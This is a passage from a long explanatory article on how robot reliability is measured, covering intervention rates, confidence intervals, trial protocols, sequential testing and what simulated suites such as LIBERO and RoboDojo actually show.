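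The missions had 67 interventions in about 2 hours 50 minutes and 4.1 kilometres, an average of one every two and a half minutes and every 62 metres. The robot still walked autonomously for more than 80% of the distance and about 90% of the time, because most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. Either the intervention rate or the share of autonomous operation would fairly describe these missions.

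The number of interventions on a mission and the share of time the robot was autonomous can give different impressions. Operators intervened seven times on a Finnish mission in which the robot sank into a bog, and seven times on one in Wytham Woods near Oxford. The published averages imply that the robot was autonomous for about 71% of the time on the Finnish mission and 92% on the English one.

The researchers took their main measures, mean time between interventions (MTBI) and mean distance between interventions, from work on self-driving cars, where the related event is a disengagement of the automated system. They calculated MTBI differently from Tommoro, as the average length of the stretches in which the robot operated on its own. The first Finnish mission lasted 576 seconds and had two interventions, which left three stretches averaging 176 seconds. Tommoro's formula, which divides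 by the number of interventions, would give 288 seconds. That formula is undefined for a mission with no interventions, while the forest method gives the length of the mission. Two Swiss missions without interventions have MTBIs of about 460 seconds only because the missions ended then.

The person with the remote control was a "safety operator", but Mattamala and colleagues report that the interventions mainly served to "help the robot" when it couldn't find a path or wasn't making progress, so most were assistance. The published count doesn't separate out the collisions that operators prevented, so readers can't calculate a safety-intervention rate from the forest data. The team is also cautious about its results because it changed the robot's hardware and software between campaigns.

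### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Suppose a company does count safety interventions separately and its rate is low. Readers will naturally take this as a sign of a safe robot. But a person can only stop a danger that arises, has to notice it, and then has to decide to act. Leaving aside needless interventions, the published rate is a product:

interventions per hour = dangerous events per hour × share noticed × share of those acted on

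A low intervention rate can result from a low value of any of the three, but only a low number of dangerous events is desirable.

Human supervisors and automatic monitors both miss some robot errors. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Late in the mission in one tunnel, the robot turned back into a long passage it had already explored instead of entering a short new one, and only a few participants recognized and corrected the mistake. In 40 real trials of a packing task, the system in *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, so a log based on its alarms would omit the other three.

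Supervisors can produce different intervention logs from identical robot behaviour, because some step in sooner than others. Jiang and colleagues used recordings, so every participant saw the same behaviour up to the moment they stepped in. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to recover. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck. If the robot had freed itself after five seconds, a novice might have logged an intervention where this participant logged none. One expert admitted that the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer. The study had only five experts, and its robot was stuck in a tunnel, where it threatened nobody. People may act sooner when a robot arm is moving towards someone.

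Teegavarapu and colleagues use a simple model of a supervisor's readiness to intervene. The supervisor steps in with one probability if the robot's progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold, and with another otherwise. A supervisor with a lower threshold will intervene less often on the same robot, so the robot will look more capable.

The ambiguity is most serious when supervision changes. Take a robot that causes ten dangerous events in 100 hours of work. An attentive supervisor who watches only this robot stops nine of them. The company then gives the supervisor twenty robots to watch, and the supervisor stops only four of every ten:

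| | One robot per supervisor | Twenty robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events per 100 robot-hours | 10 | 10 |
| Interventions per 100 robot-hours (published) | 9 | 4 |
| Dangerous events that nobody stops | 1 | 6 |

The published rate falls by more than half, while the number of dangerous events that nobody stops rises sixfold. The attentive supervisor would also record about four interventions per 100 hours if engineers had improved the robot so that it caused only four or five dangerous events in that time, so the published rate would be the same whether the company made the robot safer or gave each supervisor more robots to watch.

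Developers want one person to look after many robots. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), robots detect their own failures and join a queue for the next free operator, so nobody has to watch them all the time. The number of interventions then depends on the detector. On a task of hanging up a mug, it flagged about 78% of failed attempts, sometimes late. The paper reports that the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training. This probably reflects better robots, because the success rate rose over the same rounds. A safety-intervention rate has no similar figure to check it against unless someone also counts the dangers that nobody stopped.

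An intervention rate can also overstate how dangerous a robot is. In one of the simulated tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help, and *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) notes that some interventions are unnecessary or do harm. A nervous new supervisor could raise a safe robot's rate by intervening when there is no need.

### Near-miss logs and replay

A defender of intervention rates can reply that better records would separate the causes. A near-miss log lists every time the robot came close to causing harm, for example by moving an arm faster than a set speed within 20 centimetres of a person, whether or not anyone reacted. In the example above, a complete log would contain ten events per 100 hours under both arrangements. The company could then report that supervisors stopped nine out of ten before the change and four out of ten after it.

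Replay can help show whether a supervisor stepped in too soon. Jiang and colleagues ran their simulation forward from the point where each person intervened and compared the result with what the robot achieved alone. The novices' interventions made no significant difference to the area the robot explored, while those of the more experienced groups increased it. A company could use the same method to estimate how many of its emergency stops prevented a collision and how many came when the robot was about to stop by itself. It could also show old recordings to several reviewers and compare how many dangers each one notices.

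This reply is right in principle, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the rate, and it depends on the quality of the records. If the scanner that triggers protective stops also feeds the near-miss log, a person the scanner can't detect will be missing from both. Reviewers with video from a separate camera would catch some of those cases. Running a recording forward requires a simulator that predicts the movements of the robot and the people around it, and a worker who might have stepped out of the way is much harder to simulate than a tunnel wall. For automatic systems, Kim and colleagues recommend publishing the detector's specification and calibration data, because the intervention rate is highly sensitive to where engineers set the threshold.

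### Figure's robots at BMW

The American company Figure AI set a target of zero interventions per shift for its Figure 02 humanoid robot, which loaded sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention as a time when a human had to pause or reset the robot. During the 11-month deployment, the robot also had to complete a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift.

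All three are targets, and Figure AI doesn't give the cycle time, placement rate or number of interventions that the robot achieved. It writes that "every intervention logged" shaped its later designs, so there were presumably some, and the company has the records. Torka writes in BMW's announcement, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, that the project showed humanoids can safely perform precise, repeatable work, but gives no rates either.

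Figure reports more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running. At three parts per cycle, that is roughly 30,000 cycles in 4.5 million seconds, or one cycle every 150 seconds. At 84 seconds per cycle, the same work would have taken about 700 hours, which leaves about 550 hours, or 44% of the total, unexplained.

Several of the possible explanations are harmless. The 30,000 cycles match the 30,000 cars that Figure says the robot helped to build, so the robot may have loaded one set of parts per car and waited whenever the line was slow or stopped. The running hours may include tests and set-up, or add up the time of several robots that weren't all loading. The robot may also have been slow in the early months and reached the 84-second cycle time later. But it may equally have spent many hours halted while people reset it or repaired its forearm, the hardware that Figure says failed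 most often. The totals fit all of these explanations, and the intervention log would help to choose between them.

Figure's definition of an intervention would leave questions even if the company reported zero interventions. The measure counts both pausing a robot to protect a colleague and resetting it after a stall, so it mixes safety with assistance. It doesn't count an automatic protective stop that ends by itself, or a worker straightening a crooked part without pausing the robot. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, and the placement target allows two of them to fail. Someone presumably has to correct those two loads before the welding starts, but the shift could still be recorded as having zero interventions.

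## How many trials a rate needs and how to run them

Even a clearly defined rate is only an estimate. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in the long run has a 35% chance of completing ten trials without a failure and a 7% chance of failing at least three. The possible error in a published rate depends on the number of trials and how the testers ran them.

### The interval around a success rate

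A confidence interval is a range for the true rate under the conditions tested. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For success rates, the best simple choice is the interval that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a robot succeeds in a share p̂ of n trials, the two ends of the interval are:

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

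For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count, meaning that the count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the average for that rate. For example, a robot might succeed in 24 of 25 trials. A robot with a true rate of 80% would average 20 successes, with a standard deviation of 2, so 24 is two standard deviations above its average. This is slightly over the limit, so the interval starts just above 80%.

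| Result | Published rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 96% | 80% to 99% |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 90% to 98% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 96% | 94.6% to 97.0% |

On a line that needs 480 brackets a shift, the first result is consistent with 3 to 94 failures per shift and the last with 14 to 26, which is a narrow enough range for a manager to plan staffing.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 24 successes in 25 trials, it runs from 88% to an impossible 104%, and for 25 in 25 it has no width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems, which matters because companies mostly publish rates close to 100%.

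A small test gives only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate, even when the robot does well. With ten trials, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes and 60% to 98% for nine (*LLMs as MDP Designers*, 2026). *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite, puts the margin of error for ten trials at about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

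Estimating a rate of 96% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 trials. Few laboratories can run that many, but a robot working at Xiaomi's pace of 76 seconds a cycle would complete them in about four eight-hour shifts. A company with a robot on a working line therefore has little excuse for publishing a rate without the number of trials behind it.

Even a rough trial count helps a reader judge whether a change in success rate is real. If Xiaomi's 90.2% in March came from 129 successes in 143 cycles, the 95% confidence interval runs from 84% to 94%. The 98% from July lies above that range, which suggests a real improvement, as long as the cycles were independent.

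### Zero failures and zero interventions

A robot can complete every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Physical AI* gives the exact upper bounds on the failure rate as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

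A G2 robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) attributes the figure to AgiBot. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/2,283, or about 0.13%. The run is therefore consistent with any error rate from zero to about one in 760 tasks. At that pace, the higher rate would mean about three errors per eight-hour shift.

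It isn't clear what AgiBot counted as a task. A company press release carried by the news agency AAP gives a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds per operation. At that speed, one robot completes about 1,500 operations in eight hours, far fewer than 2,283. Either a task was smaller than an operation or more than one robot shared the work.

A longer trial in June is better evidence, although it included a fault. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, reports that G2 robots handled more than 17,000 tablets over six live-streamed days with a success rate of 99.99%. One robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets were stacked together, and a person had to step in. If both tablets count as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.04%, less than a third of the bound from the flawless run.

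Reports of the June trial give different operating hours. Zhang writes that the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., or 66 hours over the six days. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes continuous "24/7" operation by eight robots, which would be 144 hours. The success rate per tablet is the same either way, but any hourly rate would differ by a factor of more than two.

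For safety interventions, the rule of three works with hours in place of trials. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, zero interventions in T hours give an upper bound of 3/T per hour. One eight-hour shift without an intervention is therefore compatible with a long-run average of three per shift. After 1,000 shifts without one, the bound falls to three per 1,000 shifts.

### Why serious harm needs far more exposure

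When an event is rare, the rule of three requires a very large number of trials without one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

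That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The same arithmetic applies to factory robots. Figure's robot at BMW ran for more than 1,250 hours. Even if it seriously injured nobody in that time, the upper bound on its injury rate would be about one serious injury per 417 hours, which no plant would accept as proof of safety. To show a rate below one per million hours, a company would need three million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots each working 4,000 hours a year would take seven and a half years to reach that total, and the developer would probably have replaced the policy several times by then.

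*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND calculation and similar models from Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for small counts, but it doesn't apply to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution, and it matters little for a calculation based on 96 deaths.

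In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list raises a more important objection: nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much accident-free driving adds to those reasons. The same is true of robots. A force limit that holds regardless of what the policy commands can justify more confidence than any number of shifts without an incident that a company could realistically log. But someone has to test the limit, and it covers only the hazards it was designed for.

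### Why consecutive cycles count for less

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent, but cycles on a production line are not. Several cycles in a row can fail because of a wedged bracket, an hour of low sun shining into the camera, or a batch of slightly bent parts. Good conditions also persist, so a long run of successes may come from a single afternoon when conditions were easy.

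Failures also cluster by starting state. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to collect robot training data, describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time overall, with a quarter of the starting states accounting for 95% of its failures. If a bin feeder presents parts in easy positions all morning, the success rate will be high, but it will fall when the feeder starts presenting them in harder positions.

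Survey statisticians correct for this kind of dependence with the design effect. If a run has m cycles and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of r, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of cycles by the design effect gives the number of independent cycles that would carry the same information. Xiaomi's three-hour run had about 140 cycles. With a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 139 × 0.05 = 7.95, so the 140 cycles carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. The interval around 90.2% then widens to about 69% to 97%. If the 98% from July came from a similar run, its interval would start at about 79%, and the improvement could be due to chance, even though it looked real when the cycles were assumed to be independent.

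Spreading cycles over separate occasions provides much more information than extending a single run. If the correlation between cycles within a run is 0.05, a single run can never provide more information than 20 independent cycles (1/0.05), however long it lasts. If 140 cycles are split into ten runs of 14 on different days, the design effect is 1.65, so they provide as much information as about 85 independent cycles.

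The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and one run isn't enough to estimate the real value. The formula also assumes that every pair of cycles is equally correlated, but cycles a minute apart probably have more in common than cycles seven hours apart. Applied to the G2's error-free shift, the formula would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 0.13% to about 14%, which is hard to believe after the June trial. The true bound for that shift is between these figures, and only results from many separate shifts could narrow it down.

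Some researchers now account for dependence between trials. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares five policies over 420 trials, grouped into 28 blocks that each fix one instruction and layout. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole blocks, so three trials on the same layout don't count as three independent results. *LEAF* (2026) tests AI models on 40 robot tasks with three variants each. It warns that its Wilson intervals, based on 120 results per model, ignore the dependence between variants, but it groups results by task when comparing models. With only three variants per task, the effect is limited, because even if all three always had the same outcome, the 120 results would still be equivalent to 40 independent ones. The problem is much worse in continuous production, where a whole shift may be a single group.

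### A protocol for running trials

More trials don't help if the testers run them badly. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out a protocol for running trials that other researchers now use as a reference. The team, from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested it on robot arms that pushed bowls, flipped pancakes and folded shirts.

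Testers first write down what counts as success. Three researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and the third a success. They recommend a criterion as specific as pouring out all the ice and putting the cup back without tipping it over. The person who designs the behaviour should write the criterion and someone else should do the scoring, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording. Intervention counts also need clear definitions, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers fix their units and denominators in advance.

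Next, the testers match the starting states by overlaying a reference photograph on the live camera image and moving the objects until the two line up. In the shirt-folding test, two policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been given more of the easy positions, it would have looked much better than the other.

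Matched starts can also reveal that something else has changed. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials from the same four positions. If its true rate were still 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would be about one in 4,400. The old rate was no longer useful, even though the policy and the room were the same.

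When testers compare two policies, they alternate between them within one session, and the person scoring doesn't know which one is running. Alternating spreads any drift in the lighting or hardware over both policies, and blinding keeps the scorer's hopes from influencing the scores.

Finally, the testers report counts and describe the failures. On the pancake task, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Despite the gap of almost 19 points, Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate an 11% probability that the second policy is better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the first is better. Success rates also don't show how policies fail. In another test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from poor grasps. The second policy's six failures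 all came from putting the bar in the wrong place after picking it up.

Ankile and colleagues followed most of these practices in 2,550 trials. They shuffled the order, hid from the operator which policy was running, and gave every method in a round the same 50 starting states. Even so, they advise against comparing success rates across rounds, because each round used new starting states and conditions may have drifted from day to day. The error bars on their real-robot charts are Wilson intervals of one standard error, about half as wide as 95% intervals, so readers need to check the caption before interpreting whether two bars overlap.

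A factory can't choose the robot's starting states, but it can follow the rest of the protocol by setting the scoring criteria before the shift, having someone outside the project score the video, and alternating an old and a new policy hour by hour.

### What surveys find

Published studies still fall well short of this. *PhAIL* (2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested vision-language-action models on real robots. None reported confidence intervals or tests on matched trials, and they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. This is evidence of the problem, but weaker evidence that researchers have failed to adopt the protocol, because several of the papers predate it.

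*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a larger survey, covers 113 papers on robot hands, of which only 70 state how many trials a rate is based on. That share rose slightly, from three-fifths of papers before 2025 to about two-thirds of those from 2025 onwards, but the median number of trials per condition has stayed near 20 since 2024. The most common number is ten. Abuelsamen could not always tell whether a paper omitted the figure or he had missed it, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

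He also criticises the protocol itself for setting no minimum number of trials, so a team could follow every step, run ten trials and learn very little. He proposes about 100 trials to report a single rate, which keeps the margin of error within ten percentage points, and 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-percentage-point difference between two policies.

Matching reduces the number of trials needed because only the pairs in which the policies disagree help to tell them apart. Abuelsamen assumes that they disagree in 30% of pairs. With a true gap of 20 percentage points, one policy would then win about 14 of the 57 pairs and lose about three. Smaller gaps need far more trials, and *Physical AI* estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

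Nobody has yet tried Abuelsamen's proposal, and the 30% figure is a guess. Comparing two policies on three tasks, including trials with unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials. At a minute each, that is about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. This would be hard for a small laboratory but easy for a company about to sell thousands of robots.

### Stopping early

Testers under this kind of pressure may watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which biases the rate. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 90%. Its developers run ten trials and stop if all ten succeed. Otherwise, they run ten more and report all 20. They will publish a rate of 100% about 35% of the time, and the rates they publish over many such tests will average 91.7%. The average is above 90% because extra trials tend to raise a low early rate, but the developers never run the extra trials that would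 tend to lower a perfect one.

Choosing a good stretch from a longer record has a similar effect. In its press release, AgiBot claims a success rate of "over 99.9%" and more than 140 hours of cumulative operation. A robot with a true rate of 99.9% has about a 10% chance of completing 2,283 independent tasks in an eight-hour stretch without an error. But 140 hours contain 17 such stretches, and the chance that at least one has no errors is about 84%. The rule of three applies to AgiBot's eight hours if it announced the run beforehand, but not if it picked them afterwards.

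Comparisons between policies have the same weakness. If testers check for a significant difference after each of five equal batches, with a 5% error limit each time, two equally good policies will appear to differ in about 14% of comparisons. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against adding trials to a standard test after an inconclusive result. Their sequential test, STEP, accounts for repeated checks and needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

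A follow-up paper by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extends the idea to partial credit. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running score for the evidence that a new policy beats an old one. The score starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it by:

1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

The results lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets the weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, before each pair of results comes in. With a weight of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Pairs with equal results leave it unchanged. The tester stops and declares the new policy better when the score reaches 20, which at this weight takes eight wins if there are no losses.

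A gambler who starts with one euro and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros, however long they play. In the same way, if the new policy is no better than the old one, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20. The tester can therefore check the score after every pair without raising the risk of falsely claiming an improvement above 5%.

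The paper applies such tests to existing data in which two policies attempted five tasks on real robots and five in simulation. The table gives the trials needed for both policies together:

| | Fixed number of trials | Sequential, success or failure (STEP) | Sequential, partial credit (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

The savings are 25% and 36% with binary scores, and 43% and 70% with partial credit. They came almost entirely from tasks with a clear winner. On the real robots, the test with binary scores reached a decision on two of the five tasks and used all 100 trials on each of the others. With partial credit, it reached a decision on four. An older sequential method did slightly better than N-SCORE on the same hardware data, using 260 trials, so most of the gain came from stopping early and scoring in finer steps.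 However, the policy that wins on partial credit may not be the one that finishes more jobs.

Sequential tests require independent trials, so they can't validate a comparison based on one long shift. They also show only which policy is better. The success rate when the test stops is still biased, and an ordinary Wilson interval around it is too narrow. Abuelsamen recommends that testers who stop early report a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that remain valid whenever the test ends.

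## What evaluation suites measure

Independent trials from matched starting states are slower and more expensive with a real robot than in a simulator, so developers do much of their testing on evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions, most of them simulated. A suite's designers choose the tasks, objects, starting states and scoring rule in advance. Because everyone who uses the suite accepts those choices, the results are precise and easy to compare, but they apply only to the designers' conditions, which may not resemble any real workplace.

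### LIBERO

The best-known suite is LIBERO, released in 2023. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five simulated suites, found 79 new papers reporting LIBERO results in March 2026. In LIBERO's standard test, a simulated robot arm follows written instructions, such as to put a bowl in a drawer. The test has 40 tasks in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 recordings per task of a person steering the arm (*CogACT2*, 2026). Developers train a policy on these recordings and then usually run it 50 times per task from stored starting states. Software checks at the end of each run whether the goal conditions hold, such as the bowl being in the drawer.

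That makes 2,000 trials, so a rate of 97.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 97.0% to 98.3%. Some suites built on LIBERO are much larger. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) runs every policy through the same 13,400 trials, with the same 220-step limit and success checker. At a minute per trial, a real robot would need more than nine days of continuous operation to test each policy.

Two laboratories can get different scores for the same policy on the same suite, because a suite leaves some settings open. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested the policy π0 on LIBERO. It succeeded 71.2% of the time when it replanned its movements every five steps, but 65.9% when it replanned every 50. Updating the physics software also altered the starting scene of one task, and π0's successes on that task rose from 11 to 37 out of 50.

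LIBERO has also become too easy to separate good policies. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all scored between 96.52% and 98.10%.

### Changing the scene

Researchers have responded by altering LIBERO's scenes. LIBERO-Plus, from 2025, turns the 40 tasks into 10,030 variants that differ in camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise or the layout of objects. Developers train on the ordinary recordings and test on the variants without further training. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, but the loss depended heavily on what had changed:

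| Condition | ABot-M0's success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.75% |
| Changed lighting | 94.92% |
| Changed wording | 83.86% |
| Changed camera viewpoint | 65.67% |
| Changed starting position of the robot | 60.77% |

The designers may have moved the camera a long way and dimmed the lights only a little, so these numbers aren't enough to conclude that camera position matters more than lighting in general.

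Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, compared nine publicly available policies on LIBERO and on 420 of the variants, 60 for each type of change. The table shows five of them, along with a simple lookup program that the researchers wrote:

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus variants |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
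| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| Lookup program | 91.7% | 82.4% |

π0.5 and VLA-JEPA differ by half a percentage point on LIBERO but by 11.5 points on the variants. The larger gap is too big to be plausibly due to chance in 420 trials each, and a buyer comparing only LIBERO scores would have missed it.

The most surprising result comes from the lookup program, which stores about 137,000 moments from the recordings. It finds the stored moments most like the present one and carries out a weighted average of the movements that followed them. It never learns a policy, yet it succeeds in more than 90% of LIBERO trials, and its success rate drops less on the variants than that of any of the nine trained policies. A robot can therefore solve most of LIBERO, and much of LIBERO-Plus, by copying recorded movements. The program's LIBERO score drops to 77.4% when it has only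 a tenth of the recordings, and in a workplace with no recordings it would have nothing relevant to copy.

This doesn't prove that trained policies work the same way. But Grachev and colleagues also compared the movements of eight policies with the recordings, and all eight stayed closer to the nearest recording than a new human demonstration did.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that policies scoring over 90% on standard LIBERO scored 0.0% when tested with changed objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings. The policies kept making grasping movements when an irrelevant item replaced the target, and behaved the same way when the instruction was nonsense.

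That last finding makes ABot-M0's fairly good score on reworded instructions harder to interpret. A policy can succeed on a reworded instruction either by using its meaning or by ignoring it and recognizing the task from the scene. Policies may learn to ignore instructions because the wording in training data is so repetitive. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

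ABot-M0's 80% and the 0% in *LIBERO-PRO* are both robustness scores, but they come from different policies tested under different changes, and the designers decided how big those changes would be. Neither score estimates the success rate at a particular plant, because nobody chose the changes to match the differences between that plant and the training scenes.

These tests could be considered unfair because they put policies in situations they weren't trained for. Jiang, Tan and colleagues therefore made changes that stayed within the range of the training data. On LIBERO, they drew new starting states the same way as the originals, and the scores of three policies moved by less than one percentage point. The policies had not just memorized the stored starting states, so a LIBERO score is a sound measure of performance within LIBERO's narrow range.

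CALVIN, another simulated suite, did worse on this check. A CALVIN trial is a chain of five tasks. The released test always places the blocks in the same positions, although the positions vary in training. When the researchers varied the positions in the test too, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks per trial to 3.14.

### Small gains and shortcuts

Developers often use LIBERO to claim that a new policy beats the previous best. Jiang, Tan and colleagues checked whether the published scores were enough to show that such gains were statistically significant. They were enough for only 19.8% of claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on a suite called SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other claims may still be correct, since for many of them the published totals are compatible with either a significant or an insignificant gain.

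Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 simulated trials (97%) and a new one succeeds in 490 of the same 500 (98%). If the new policy succeeded in all of the old one's 485 trials and five more, the improvement is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. But if it succeeded in all 15 trials where the old one failed and failed in ten where the old one succeeded, the difference could easily be chance. Only the trial-by-trial results can distinguish these cases. The simulator already records them, so developers could publish them with almost no extra work.

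The audit also tested whether a high score requires the abilities that readers associate with it. The researchers built a policy with about 90 million adjustable parameters, very small by current standards, that couldn't read instructions and instead received a number identifying each task. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on LIBERO's four groups, within one percentage point of the best published result on all but the last. The researchers reported the best of several saved versions, which raises the scores slightly. A high LIBERO score alone therefore can't establish that a robot understands instructions. This is not a criticism of any particular policy, since one that does understand instructions would also score well.

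### Harder suites

One remedy is to build suites that are harder to solve by copying. Yang and colleagues combined 395,092 trials of 44 policies on four suites to estimate each task's difficulty. In all 69 cases where a task had both a fixed and a randomized version, the randomized one was harder. On RoboTwin 2.0, a policy that scores 50% on the fixed version of a task would typically score about 8% on the randomized version.

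RoboDojo, released in July 2026, is the hardest of the four suites. By October, the best specialized robot policy had scored 42% on it. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials, almost never succeeds on RoboDojo.

A policy that does well on several suites is still likely to do well on another, at least in simulation. Yang and colleagues hid a policy's results on one suite and predicted them from its results on the others. Their predictions of its average score were off by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 points for a guess based on the other policies' average. The largest errors came from policies that did much better or much worse on the hidden suite than on the others. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT tuned for LIBERO, the predicted LIBERO score was 58% and the actual score was 97%.

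General-purpose language models have also begun to do well on these tests. In November, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which such models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

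The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes. The 95% interval would be 51% to 70% if the episodes were independent, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because ten episodes of one task have a lot in common. The test is more relevant to a move between workplaces than standard LIBERO, since the model has to apply what it learned in one set of rooms to another. But the same designers built both sets, and simulated rooms don't include worn grippers or slippery floors unless someone adds them.

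The score also depends on the software between the model and the robot. In Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller or used simple orientation tools. A buyer who connects the same model to a different controller shouldn't expect the same success rate.

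### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Running more simulated trials does not correct a simulator's inaccurate model of friction. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality, a million simulated trials will produce a very narrow confidence interval around 80%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this error with a small number of real trials. They start by defining the range of objects and starting positions that interests them and drawing scenes from it at random. They recreate every scene in the simulator and run the policy there. For a small random share of the scenes, they also run the policy on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is:

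(1/N) × Σ (simulated result) + (1/n) × Σ (real result − simulated result)

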